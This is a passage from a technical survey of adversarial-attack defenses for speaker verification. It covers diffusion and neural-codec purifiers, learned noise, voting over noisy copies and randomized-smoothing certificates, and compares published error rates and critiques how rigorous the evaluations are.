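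In other respects, identification is the easier test for a defense. An identification system picks the highest of ten scores, so processing that lowers all ten equally doesn't change the result, but it would make a verifier with a fixed threshold reject more genuine customers. With only ten speakers, random guessing is right 10% of the time, and a transformation can blur voices considerably before the system confuses people who sound quite different. In the 2021 verification tests, noise raised the EER on unattacked speech from about 2% to 21%. This suggests that the ten-speaker accuracies on unattacked recordings understate how many errors these transformations would cause at a bank.

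The failures of smoothing and filtering probably carry over to current neural verifiers better than the successes of the constant-rate codecs and added noise. Nothing about an i-vector system makes smoothing or filtering unusually easy to attack, and exact gradients are simpler to compute through a neural verifier. SpeakerGuard, the platform the team built for these experiments, is public along with the attacked recordings, so other researchers can repeat the tests with closer approximations of the codecs and with newer verifiers.

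## Diffusion models and neural codecs as purifiers

Since 2023, researchers have built purifiers from diffusion models and neural codecs. Diffusion models, developed to generate images and sound, add noise to a recording and then remove it. Neural codecs, developed to compress speech, turn the recording into a short code and rebuild it. These methods resemble the older defenses of adding plain noise and applying ordinary compression. Attackers who knew about those defenses had already weakened them, so it matters how much protection the networks themselves add.

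### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model starts with a forward process that mixes a recording x with random noise ε, drawn separately for each sample from a standard normal distribution. After t steps, the result is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon, \qquad \bar{\alpha}_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} (1-\beta_i)$$

The designer fixes the small numbers β in advance. If the first one is 0.0001, one step multiplies the speech by 0.99995, which barely changes it, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. In 16-bit audio, this standard deviation is about 328 units, or about eleven times the largest change an attacker can make if limited to 30 units per sample.

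During training, the developer mixes known noise into clean recordings, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to estimate that noise from the mixture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \big\|_2^2$$

The reverse process uses the estimate to go back one step at a time:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad c_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

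Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $c_t$ sets how much of it one step removes. The last term adds fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma$. To generate new speech, the model starts from pure noise and runs every denoising step. A purifier starts from the incoming recording, adds only a few steps' worth of noise, and runs the same number of denoising steps. The added noise should mask the perturbation, and the network, having learned what natural speech is like, should then restore only the speech.

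### How much noise to add

The theoretical argument for diffusion purification is that, as t grows, the distribution of attacked recordings with added noise becomes steadily more similar to that of clean recordings with added noise. But this does not guarantee a correct result for any single input. *NADD* (2026), a study of image purifiers, points out that the restored sample may belong to a different class from the original. In speaker verification, the restored recording could sound natural but resemble a different speaker. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, describe the choice of t as a compromise, because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much erases the content.

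Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this compromise for audio in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, using a purifier called AudioPure. The classifier they defended recognized spoken digits, not speakers. The table shows its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack computed through the purifier, for different limits on the change per sample.

| Limit | No purifier | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
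|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 90% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 0% | 76% | 89% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 70% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 21% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

Larger perturbations need more noise, but the operator has to choose the amount of noise before knowing the perturbation's size. The researchers chose three diffusion steps, which left 97% accuracy on unattacked recordings. In their tests, purifying the waveform worked better than purifying the spectrogram. Under a 100-step ℓ2 attack, accuracy was 84% with the waveform purifier and 49% with a diffusion model for spectrograms.

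Telling ten digits apart is much easier than telling whether two recordings come from the same person, so a verifier can probably tolerate fewer steps.

### DAP and its successors

Bai, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, built the first diffusion purifier for speaker verification, called DAP. AudioPure's network had seen only ordinary recordings, but DAP's also trained on examples attacked with PGD. DAP receives a spectrogram of the recording as a guide and needs six reverse steps. The researchers tested it on 1,000 VoxCeleb1 trials with ECAPA-TDNN, against 50-step attacks by someone unaware of the defense. These were the EERs:

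| Purifier | No attack | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| Nine self-supervised models in a chain | 35.8% | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| Added noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| DAP, 1,000 training iterations | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| DAP, 80,000 training iterations | 1.3% | 7.1% | 2.1% |

The self-supervised chain from 2021 had already slightly reduced the accuracy of older verifiers, and it made this newer verifier almost useless on genuine speech. DAP worked well, but adding plain noise worked nearly as well. With longer training, DAP did less harm to genuine speech but was less effective against PGD.

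DAP's clearer advantage was sound quality. On PESQ, a standard measure that predicts how listeners would rate speech on a scale up to about 4.5, DAP scored 3.12, while added noise scored 1.56. Five listeners compared 50 purified samples with the originals. They heard no difference in 52% of cases, slight noise in 36% and significant noise in 12%.

The 2023 paper describes DAP as first adding noise to the attacked recording. But according to a 2026 paper with the same first author, DAP skips that stage and applies the reverse process directly to the attacked audio. In the 2026 tests, a retrained DAP left an EER of 28.15% under a 50-step attack, far higher than the EERs of purifiers that add noise.

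Two successors appeared in 2024. TDAP adds text as a second guide for the reconstruction. TDP purifies a mel spectrogram in two stages and then generates a waveform with a vocoder, which is faster but lowers the audio quality.

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces SSNI, which sets the noise level for each input instead of using one level for all. A second network estimates how far an input lies from typical clean data, and SSNI adds more noise to inputs that are further away. On small images, it raised the accuracy of the purifier DiffPure from 89.71% to 93.29% without an attack, but only from 47.98% to 48.63% under a strong adaptive attack, suggesting that it mainly helps by sparing clean inputs unnecessary noise.

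### What a neural codec discards

A neural codec consists of an encoder, a quantizer and a decoder. The encoder turns each short frame of speech into a vector r. The quantizer replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, then looks up the remaining error in a second codebook, and so on:

$$q_k = \arg\min_{e \in C_k} \| r_k - e \|_2, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k$$

The decoder rebuilds the waveform from the sum of the chosen entries. Suppose a frame is a single number, the first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second contains multiples of 0.1 from −0.2 to 0.2. A value of 0.62 becomes 0.5 plus 0.1, or 0.6. If a perturbation raises the value to 0.64, the codec chooses the same entries and the perturbation disappears. But if it raises the value to 0.66, the second entry becomes 0.2 and the output rises from 0.6 to 0.7, which is more than double the change in the input.

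*Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* also tested codecs as purifiers. An uninformed attack raised the EER of an x-vector system to 74.05% with a small perturbation and 95.65% with one three times as large. The Descript codec lowered these figures to 15.84% and 40.75%, while raising the EER on genuine speech from 2.88% to 3.32%. With the larger perturbation, the same codec detected 99.3% of attacked recordings with 1% false alarms. Detection is easier because the codec only has to shift the score noticeably, while purification requires it to bring the score back to the correct side of the threshold.

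An informed attacker needs a gradient through the quantizer, and usually gets one by treating the quantizer as the identity function. This method failed against conventional codecs in 2022, but its failure did not show that they were secure. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, found the same problem with neural codecs in speech recognition. With the EnCodec codec in front of the Whisper recognizer, an attacker who ignored the codec and could change each sample by up to 0.001 caused a word error rate of 10.53%. An attacker who used the identity function and had five times that limit caused only 7.10%, although more knowledge and a larger limit should not make an attack weaker.

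Prescott and colleagues then replaced the hard choice of a codebook entry with a weighted average while computing the attack:

$$\tilde{Q}(r) = \sum_j w_j e_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|_2^2/\tau)}{\sum_\ell \exp(-\|r-e_\ell\|_2^2/\tau)}$$

Lowering τ during the attack brings the average closer to a hard choice. The final test used the real codec. This attack caused many more errors than the one using the identity function when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. It also largely removed the apparent advantage of a moderate number. The researchers did not tune the attack to each codec, so a stronger version may exist.

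### Nine purifiers on the same trials

Bai and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these purifiers in July 2026, when they introduced their positive-incentive noise predictor (PnP). They used 4,000 VoxCeleb1 trials, with 50 target and 50 non-target trials for each enrolled speaker. One more false acceptance and one more false rejection together raise the EER by 0.05 percentage points, so a difference of a few tenths of a point reflects only a handful of recordings.

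The next table shows EERs for ECAPA-TDNN under three 50-step white-box attacks computed on the undefended verifier. It also shows the success rate of FAKEBOB at a fixed threshold. SpeechTokenizer and AcademiCodec are neural codecs. PnP-Diff is the learned noise predictor, and PnP-Diff-2 adds two steps of noise instead of one.

| Purifier | No attack | MI-FGSM | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ∞ | FAKEBOB success |
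|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | 75.75% | 70.60% | 76.60% |
| DAP | 1.65% | 28.15% | 21.85% | 15.10% | 6.40% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 3.55% | 3.75% | 2.87% |
| AudioPure with SSNI | 2.95% | 4.05% | 3.70% | 3.75% | 3.20% |
| Added noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 3.35% | 3.60% | 3.13% |
| Descript codec | 1.70% | 18.85% | 16.45% | 13.45% | 3.33% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50% | 9.85% | 8.65% | 7.40% | 5.67% |
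| AcademiCodec | 5.35% | 8.65% | 8.25% | 8.30% | 2.40% |
| PnP-Diff | 1.75% | 4.45% | 3.55% | 3.50% | 3.40% |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 2.40% | 4.10% | 3.40% | 3.35% | 2.40% |

Adding noise, a simple early defense, matched AudioPure almost exactly. The codecs gave less protection. Of these, the Descript codec preserved genuine speech best but was the weakest against the white-box attacks. All the purifiers did well against FAKEBOB, whose recordings usually end up close to the threshold.

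Sample-specific noise (SSNI) brought no improvement here and made AudioPure about 20 times slower. The real-time factor, which is the processing time divided by the length of the recording, rose from 0.050 to 1.085 with SSNI, so a four-second recording took more than four seconds to process.

### The noising step on its own

Bai and colleagues then tested which stage of AudioPure provided the protection by comparing the full method with a version that added the noise but never removed it. The figures are EERs under a 50-step MI-FGSM attack.

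| Steps | Full AudioPure, no attack | Full AudioPure, attacked | Noise only, no attack | Noise only, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90% | 3.85% | 2.80% | 4.05% |
| 2 | 4.35% | 4.70% | 4.15% | 4.90% |
| 3 | 6.40% | 7.00% | 5.70% | 5.95% |

With one step, noise alone lowered the EER from 69.35% to 4.05%, and adding the denoiser lowered it only to 3.85%, a difference of four trials in 2,000. Scaling the recording without adding noise left the EER at 69.35%. The denoiser took most of the processing time, with a real-time factor of 0.078 for the full method and 0.007 for the noise alone.

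The researchers concluded that the noise is the main source of robustness. But their audio measurements suggest that the difference was small because the denoiser's output was still about as noisy as its input. The signal-to-distortion ratio, which compares the power of the speech with that of everything else in the purified recording, was 12.49 dB for AudioPure and 12.42 dB for plain noise. The noise may have remained because AudioPure's published equations add fresh noise in the last reverse step, as strong as the noise from the first forward step. Another possible reason is that its designers developed it on one-second recordings of spoken digits, which differ greatly from VoxCeleb interviews. With two or three steps, the denoiser even harmed genuine speech. So the experiment shows that this denoiser contributed almost nothing, while a better one might help or hurt.

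### Learning which noise to add

If the noise does most of the work, it may be possible to choose noise that disturbs genuine speech less. PnP replaces the purely random noise with a mixture:

$$\epsilon_\omega(x) = \lambda \frac{\tilde{\epsilon}(x)}{\|\tilde{\epsilon}(x)\|_2} + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\, \epsilon$$

A network computes the first part from the recording, and the second part is ordinary random noise. The value of λ is 0.7. PnP-Diff mixes the result with the speech using the forward equation of a diffusion model, without a reverse process. A simpler variant, PnP-Gaussian, adds the result to the speech.

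If the program followed the formula literally, the learned part would be negligible. It would have a vector length of 0.7 over the whole recording, compared with about 180 for the random part of a four-second recording. The program presumably scales the two parts differently, since PnP-Diff had a lower EER on genuine speech (1.75%) than plain noise at half the usual strength (2.20%).

For training, the researchers attacked recordings of known speakers with 50 steps of ℓ2 PGD on ECAPA-TDNN. The predictor processes each original recording $x^{gen}$ and its attacked version $x^{adv}$, and a verifier with fixed parameters compares both outputs with the original. Training minimizes

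$$\max(0,\, m - s(x^{gen}, \hat{x}^{gen})) + \max(0,\, m - s(x^{gen}, \hat{x}^{adv})) + \gamma\big(\|\epsilon_\omega(x^{gen})\|_2^2 + \|\epsilon_\omega(x^{adv})\|_2^2\big)$$

The first term keeps genuine speech recognizable, and the second moves attacked speech back toward the original speaker. Neither has any further effect once the score exceeds m, which is 0.9 for PnP-Diff. The last term limits the learned noise. The name "positive-incentive noise" comes from a theory of noise that makes a task easier. Here, the noise helps by moving the embedding in a useful direction.

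PnP-Diff's main benefit over added noise was for genuine users. The two had similar EERs under attack, but without an attack PnP-Diff's was 1.75% against 2.95%. PnP-Diff had an advantage because it was trained on the verifier and one of the attacks used in the test, while AudioPure and added noise had no prior exposure to either. Still, it also worked for three other networks, with attacks computed separately for each. The EERs under 50-step MI-FGSM were 2.90% for CAM++ and 0.70% for both ResNet and SimAMResNet. PnP-Diff ran at a real-time factor of 0.014, including the verifier, and was more than three times as fast as AudioPure.

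### Sound quality and detection

The quality of purified audio matters if a person or a speech recognizer has to use it. Verification does not require pleasant audio, and an operator can keep the original recording for other purposes. Bai and colleagues measured quality on attacked VoxCeleb recordings by counting word errors in Whisper's transcripts.

| Purifier | PESQ | Speech-to-distortion ratio | Word error rate |
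|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 34.70 dB | 4.69% |
| AudioPure | 1.44 | 12.49 dB | 8.64% |
| Added noise, σ = 0.01 | 1.44 | 12.42 dB | 8.49% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 1.06 | −9.45 dB | 23.69% |
| PnP-Diff | 1.61 | 13.09 dB | 6.15% |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 1.17 | 3.67 dB | 9.61% |
| PnP-Diff with its own denoiser | 3.59 | 21.14 dB | 5.80% |

PnP-Diff-2's distortion of the speech has about three times the amplitude of PnP-Diff's. The system in the last row adds a diffusion denoiser trained on PnP's noise, and this one does remove noise. It also weakens the protection somewhat, raising the EER under 50-step MI-FGSM from 4.45% to 5.45%.

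The purifiers can also detect attacks by measuring how much purification shifts the verification score. Against uninformed 50-step PGD, at a 1% false-alarm rate, PnP-Diff detected 96.60% of attacks, SpeechTokenizer 95.95%, AudioPure 94.75% and plain noise 94.55%. The mask diffusion detector *MDD* had detected 94.10% of attacks of the same kind. Bai and colleagues did not test attackers who tried to avoid detection.

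### Attackers who know the purifier

In the adaptive test, the attacker had the parameters of the purifier and the verifier and computed gradients through both together. The researchers report results for one attack, MI-FGSM with 50 steps. They also submitted the resulting recordings to the verifier without the purifier. The table gives the EERs.

| Purifier | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware | Same recordings, purifier removed |
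|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure | 3.85% | 10.40% | 8.60% |
| Added noise, σ = 0.01 | 3.80% | 41.60% | 2.40% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70% | 53.30% | 1.20% |
| PnP-Diff | 4.45% | 11.15% | 14.60% |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 4.10% | 9.35% | 2.70% |
| PnP-Diff with its own denoiser | 5.45% | 20.60% | 5.10% |

Plain noise and AudioPure now differ by a factor of four, although they were almost indistinguishable in every earlier comparison. PnP-Diff-2 had the lowest error, but its EER still more than doubled. Taken at face value, the results show that a neural purifier can be much harder to attack than noise alone.

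AudioPure's result is hard to reconcile with its audio. If its output is nearly the same as speech with plain noise added, many recordings that still fool the verifier after plain noise is added should also fool it after AudioPure. An attacker could leave the denoiser out of the gradient calculation and attack only the noising step, but Bai and colleagues do not report this attack. The recordings made to attack AudioPure were also weak against the undefended verifier, producing an EER of only 8.60%, compared with 69.35% for an ordinary attack of the same length. The search through AudioPure may have made little progress.

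A further weakness is that Bai and colleagues do not mention expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the random noise at every step. Suppose the average gradient for one audio sample is 1, but the noise makes individual gradients vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. A gradient from one draw then has the right sign only about 58% of the time, compared with about 92% for an average over 50 draws. Without averaging, many steps go the wrong way and cancel out others, so the defense looks stronger than it is.

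Using MI-FGSM reduces this problem somewhat. With a momentum factor of 1, as in this test, the attack adds up the gradients from all previous steps. If each step uses new noise, the later steps combine gradients from dozens of noise draws, although these gradients are computed at slightly different points. The early steps have few previous gradients to add, and each sample needs 30 consistent steps out of 50 to reach the permitted limit. The adaptive figures for AudioPure and the PnP variants are therefore best read as lower bounds on what an informed attacker could achieve.

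The 41.60% result for plain noise may instead overstate the attack's success. A perturbation that works despite strong random noise should also have some effect without it, yet the figure for the bare verifier on these recordings was 2.40%. This could happen if the attack and the final test used the same noise, so that the perturbation fitted one particular draw. Bai and colleagues do not say whether they drew the noise again. An operator would, and the attack might then succeed less often.

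Image research shows how much a better gradient can change such results. Sun and colleagues attacked DiffPure with 20 draws per step. Accuracy was 81.90% when the attacker replaced the purifier's gradient with the identity function, and 47.98% when the attacker differentiated through the purification process. The 2023 AudioPure paper did test EOT and found that more draws hardly mattered, but it computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing intermediate results instead of storing them. Later work on images recommended replacing the adjoint method because its gradients were not accurate enough, and averaging over more draws cannot correct an error that recurs in every draw.

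A stronger test of PnP-Diff could use 200 steps with 50 draws each, for a total of 10,000 gradients per recording instead of 50. Running this over 4,000 trials would take a lot of computation. But an attacker needs only one successful recording, and at the measured speed, 10,000 passes of a four-second recording through PnP-Diff and the verifier would take less than ten minutes on one graphics card. Computing the gradients as well might take two or three times as long.

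## Voting over noisy copies and the robustness that can be proved

If a verifier adds noise to a recording and scores the result once, its decision depends partly on chance. Scoring many noisy copies and combining the results removes most of this randomness. With enough copies, the operator can also prove that no perturbation below a certain size would change the decision.

### Averaging the scores of nearby recordings

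Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Voting for the right answer*, treat adversarial recordings as blind spots, small regions of the input space where the verifier is wrong. If these regions are small, most recordings a short distance away should lie outside them. The defense therefore makes K copies of the test recording, adds fresh Gaussian noise of strength σ to each, and scores them all against the enrolled voice. It then averages their scores with the score of the original, $s^0$:

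$$s_{\text{vote}} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} s^k$$

The system accepts the speaker if this average exceeds the usual threshold. Despite the paper's title, the defense doesn't count votes, so one copy with a very high score can outweigh several that score below the threshold.

The researchers trained two ResNet-34 verifiers with different pooling layers on VoxCeleb. They set the thresholds on 27,720 trials, where both networks had an EER of about 2.5%. They then attacked another 10,000 trials with five steps of BIM. In the main test, the attacker knew the verifier's parameters but not the defense. The next table shows results for one of the networks with K = 50. The paper gives no unit for σ or the perturbation limit ε, but the values are consistent with 16-bit audio.

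| Defense | False acceptances, no attack | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | False rejections, no attack | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24% | 71.83% | 89.38% | 2.56% | 74.92% | 91.94% |
| Median filter | 0.98% | 6.30% | 12.35% | 19.55% | 40.80% | 55.42% |
| Voting, σ = 15 | 2.32% | 27.55% | 69.20% | 2.82% | 33.56% | 73.74% |
| Voting, σ = 30 | 2.16% | 10.62% | 29.66% | 3.32% | 16.78% | 42.52% |
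| Voting, σ = 60 | 2.14% | 4.63% | 9.43% | 4.95% | 10.74% | 21.77% |
| Voting, σ = 120 | 1.61% | 2.54% | 3.60% | 8.12% | 12.18% | 16.67% |

The noise had to be several times stronger than the perturbation to work. It also lowered everyone's scores a little while the threshold stayed the same, so genuine users failed more often and fewer impostors got in even without an attack. The lower scores account for only a small part of the protection.

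Adding copies improved the defense until K reached about 10, and also raised the false rejection rate for genuine users. The formula may explain both effects. The original recording, with its perturbation intact, is one of the K + 1 recordings in the average. Suppose it scores 0.80, its noisy copies score 0.30 on average, and the threshold is 0.35. The combined score is 0.38 with five copies, so the system accepts the impostor, but 0.31 with 50 copies, so it rejects the recording. Part of the apparent benefit of more copies may therefore come from diluting the original, which the designers could have left out of the average.

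### How the informed attack worked

To simulate an attacker with full knowledge, the researchers ran BIM on the combined score instead of the original recording's score. At each step, the attacker averaged the scores of the recording and five randomly drawn noisy copies, computed the gradient of that average, and moved every sample in the direction of the gradient's sign. The attack took five steps of one unit each, with a total limit of five units. The defender also used five copies, with σ = 60. The researchers used only five copies because they lacked the computing power for more.

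| Defense | False acceptances, attacker unaware | Attacker aware | False rejections, attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian filter | 56.86% | 60.13% | 62.22% | 64.53% |
| Voting, five copies | 10.66% | 13.29% | 24.68% | 27.75% |

The attack is a small version of expectation over transformation (EOT), with 30 gradients per recording. When Chen and colleagues used EOT against a noise defense in 2022, their attack kept improving up to about 50 draws per step. The Gaussian filter's result also suggests that the attack here is weak, because knowing about the filter gained the attacker only about three points, even though the filter has no randomness and its gradient is exact.

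Wu and colleagues also gave the attacker more steps and found that the error rates leveled off after about ten, which they took as further evidence of robustness. But in their setup, the step size is the limit divided by the number of steps, so a sample can reach the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. If the noise leaves the sign of the gradient correct 70% of the time, a sample moves by 40% of the limit on average, however many steps there are. If they kept this rule in the longer attacks, some leveling off was unavoidable. An attacker could use larger steps and let the projection enforce the limit.

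In the paper's conclusion, the team says it was not familiar with adaptive attacks and promises stronger ones. The results show that averaging works well against perturbations made for the undefended verifier, but they give little indication of how it would perform against a determined attacker who knows about the defense.

### Nine votes

A true majority vote makes it easier to see what averaging over noise can achieve. Suppose the system makes nine noisy copies of an impostor's recording, decides on each one separately, and accepts if at least five pass. If each copy passes with probability p, the impostor gets in with probability

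$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

| Chance that one copy passes | Nine votes | 51 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% | 93% |

Adding votes makes whichever outcome is more likely on a single copy even more likely overall. An attacker who ignores the defense might fool the system on any one copy 30% of the time, and the majority vote then errs about 10% of the time. An adaptive attacker who raises that rate to 60% gets in 73% of the time, more often than if the system had used a single copy.

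Voting fixes one weakness of random defenses, which is that an attacked recording can pass by luck. In the 2021 test of added noise against FAKEBOB, an attacked recording passed 5.2% of the time on average. If every recording had this chance, a majority vote over nine noisy copies would reduce it to about 0.004%, and repeated attempts would hardly help the attacker.

However, the calculation assumes that the errors come from the noise. The noise is drawn independently for each copy, but the underlying recording is the same. If 30% of attacked recordings pass on every copy and the rest pass on none, the pass rate is 30% for a single copy and also for a vote over many.

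Voting may help a query attack such as FAKEBOB, which random scores had hindered. An average over 50 copies fluctuates only about a seventh as much as a single score, so a system that returns the average gives the attacker a clearer signal.

### From a vote to a proof

If an attacker changes a recording slightly, the noisy copies of the new recording largely overlap with those of the old one. The share of copies that pass can therefore change only so much. Randomized smoothing turns this observation into a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that most later work uses. Let f be any classifier, and let the smoothed classifier g return the class that f chooses most often when the input has Gaussian noise:

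$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose that f returns the most frequent class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_A \ge p_B$. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a fraction $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. It is 0 for $p$ = 50% and about 2.33 for $p$ = 99%. $R$ is the certified radius, and a recording with such a guarantee has a certificate.

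A verifier with a fixed enrolled voice and threshold has only two possible answers. In that case $p_B = 1 - p_A$, and the formula becomes

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) \qquad \text{if } p_A > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With σ = 0.01 and 99% of noisy copies rejected, R is about 0.023. The proof considers the worst verifier that could have produced this result. Any perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by its own length. The worst verifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, so the shift pushes as many copies across as possible. Under such a verifier, the share of rejected copies falls to

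$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

A perturbation of length 0.01 lowers the share from 99% to at worst 91%, so the impostor still loses the vote. At a length of 0.023, the share could fall to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the bound is tight, so no larger radius can be proved from the vote probabilities alone. A real verifier may be more robust than the bound guarantees, but proving that would require knowing more about the verifier.

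The theorem holds for any f, including a neural network of any size or a system with random steps of its own. Its other conditions are more demanding:

- The system must use the vote for its actual decisions, since the certificate covers g and not f.
- The noise must be Gaussian and have the same strength everywhere in the input space. A defense that adjusts the noise to each recording, as sample-specific noise injection does, falls outside the theorem.
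- The perturbation must be an addition to the same list of numbers that receives the noise.
- $p_A$ must be a valid lower bound on the true probability.

An operator can estimate $p_A$ only by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose the verifier rejects 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies. At 99.9% confidence, the true probability is then at least about 99.0%, which gives the radius of 0.023. Nine copies would be too few to certify any radius at this confidence level, even if the verifier rejected all of them, because a verifier that rejects just under half of all copies would still reject nine in a row more than once in 1,000 tries.

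According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method's main weakness is the computing time needed to make and certify decisions. An operator can certify a sample of recordings in advance to assess the system, but every live decision still requires a vote.

A certificate also guarantees only that the decision stays the same within the certified radius, not that it is correct. An impostor whose natural voice passes the vote can be accepted with a large certified radius. A live system receives only the recording as it is after any attack, not the original. If the system accepts that recording with certified radius R, it would also have accepted any other recording within that distance. An attacker who submitted the recording therefore either used a perturbation larger than R or would have been accepted without one.

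### Certificates for speaker embeddings

*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) applied randomized smoothing to speaker identification in a small case study. Its system first classified speakers by gender and reached higher certified accuracy than a system without this step. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks…* presented its noise defense as randomized smoothing and noted that the guarantee covers only the ℓ2 norm.

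The most detailed study so far is by Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, first posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They smooth the embedding instead of counting decisions. Let f(x) be the embedding, scaled to length 1. The smoothed embedding g(x) is the average of f over noisy copies, and the system assigns the recording to the nearest enrolled speaker. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the stored embeddings of the nearest and second-nearest speakers, the certificate is

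$$\phi = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g(x)\cdot(c_1-c_2)}{2\,\|c_1-c_2\|_2}, \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\phi)$$

φ takes the place of the vote probability, but it is usually much closer to one half. Suppose the product of g(x) with $c_1$ is 0.6 and with $c_2$ is 0.3, and the two enrolled speakers have a cosine similarity of 0.4. Then φ is 0.637, and with σ = 0.01 the radius is 0.0035. Even if noise had no effect on the embedding, and the embedding matched $c_1$ exactly and was at a right angle to $c_2$, the radius would be only about 0.0105. The radius is small because the theorem must allow for embeddings that swing as far as possible in the wrong direction just outside the sampled region.

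The researchers tested ECAPA-TDNN and a Pyannote model, which works directly on the waveform. By default they enrolled 1,118 speakers with five recordings each, tested three-second recordings of 118 speakers, and drew up to 100,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.01. Smoothing reduced accuracy, raising the EER from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for Pyannote. Certification took about 120 seconds with ECAPA-TDNN and 30 with Pyannote.

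The certified radii were a few thousandths, only slightly larger than those of Smoothed Embeddings, an earlier method for recognizing classes from few examples. Stronger noise enlarged the radii but lowered accuracy. Enrolling more speakers made certification harder, since the second-nearest speaker was likely to be closer. In an empirical test, the Pyannote model withstood far larger PGD perturbations than its certificates cover, with and without smoothing. Korzh and colleagues caution that stronger attacks exist. True robustness lies between the certificate, which is a lower limit, and the smallest perturbation that any attack can find to fool the model.

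The statistical guarantee is also weaker than the setting of α = 0.001 suggests. To identify the two nearest speakers reliably, the algorithm needs a valid confidence interval for every enrolled speaker. The paper gives the error probability for K speakers as

$$q = 1-(1-\alpha)^{K+1}$$

With 1,118 speakers, q is about 67%. The real error rate is probably much lower, because intervals of this type are wide, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. Setting α to one in a million would reduce q to about 0.1% but widen the intervals by about 40% for the same number of copies. That seems acceptable, since varying α between 0.01 and 0.0001 made little difference to certified accuracy.

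### Certifying a verifier

Korzh and colleagues state that the embedding method cannot certify verification because it needs two enrolled speakers to compare. The basic theorem still applies to verification, since accepting and rejecting are two classes. They also report that ordinary smoothing over classes gave larger radii than the embedding method in identification.

Averaged scores can have a certificate as well. By a result that Cohen and colleagues cite, if h takes values between 0 and 1 and $\hat h$ is its average over the noise, $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h)$ changes by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$. A cosine score s fits this range when rescaled to (1 + s)/2. For an average score $\bar s$ and a threshold θ, this gives

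$$R = \sigma\,\left|\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\bar s}{2}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\right)\right|$$

With σ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.40, averaging certifies a radius of 0.004 for an impostor with an average score of 0.10. If 99% of the same noisy copies score below 0.40, counting votes certifies 0.023, almost six times as much, even though averaging keeps more information about each copy. To qualify for a guarantee, the averaging defense from 2021 would also have to leave out the original recording, because that recording's score isn't smoothed.

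### What the radius measures

A radius of 0.023 means little without knowing the length and loudness of the recording and the point where the system adds the noise. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, measured how much such details matter. They certified classifiers of spoken keywords and environmental sounds, not speakers, and expressed each radius as a signal-to-noise ratio:

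$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{cert}} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{R}$$

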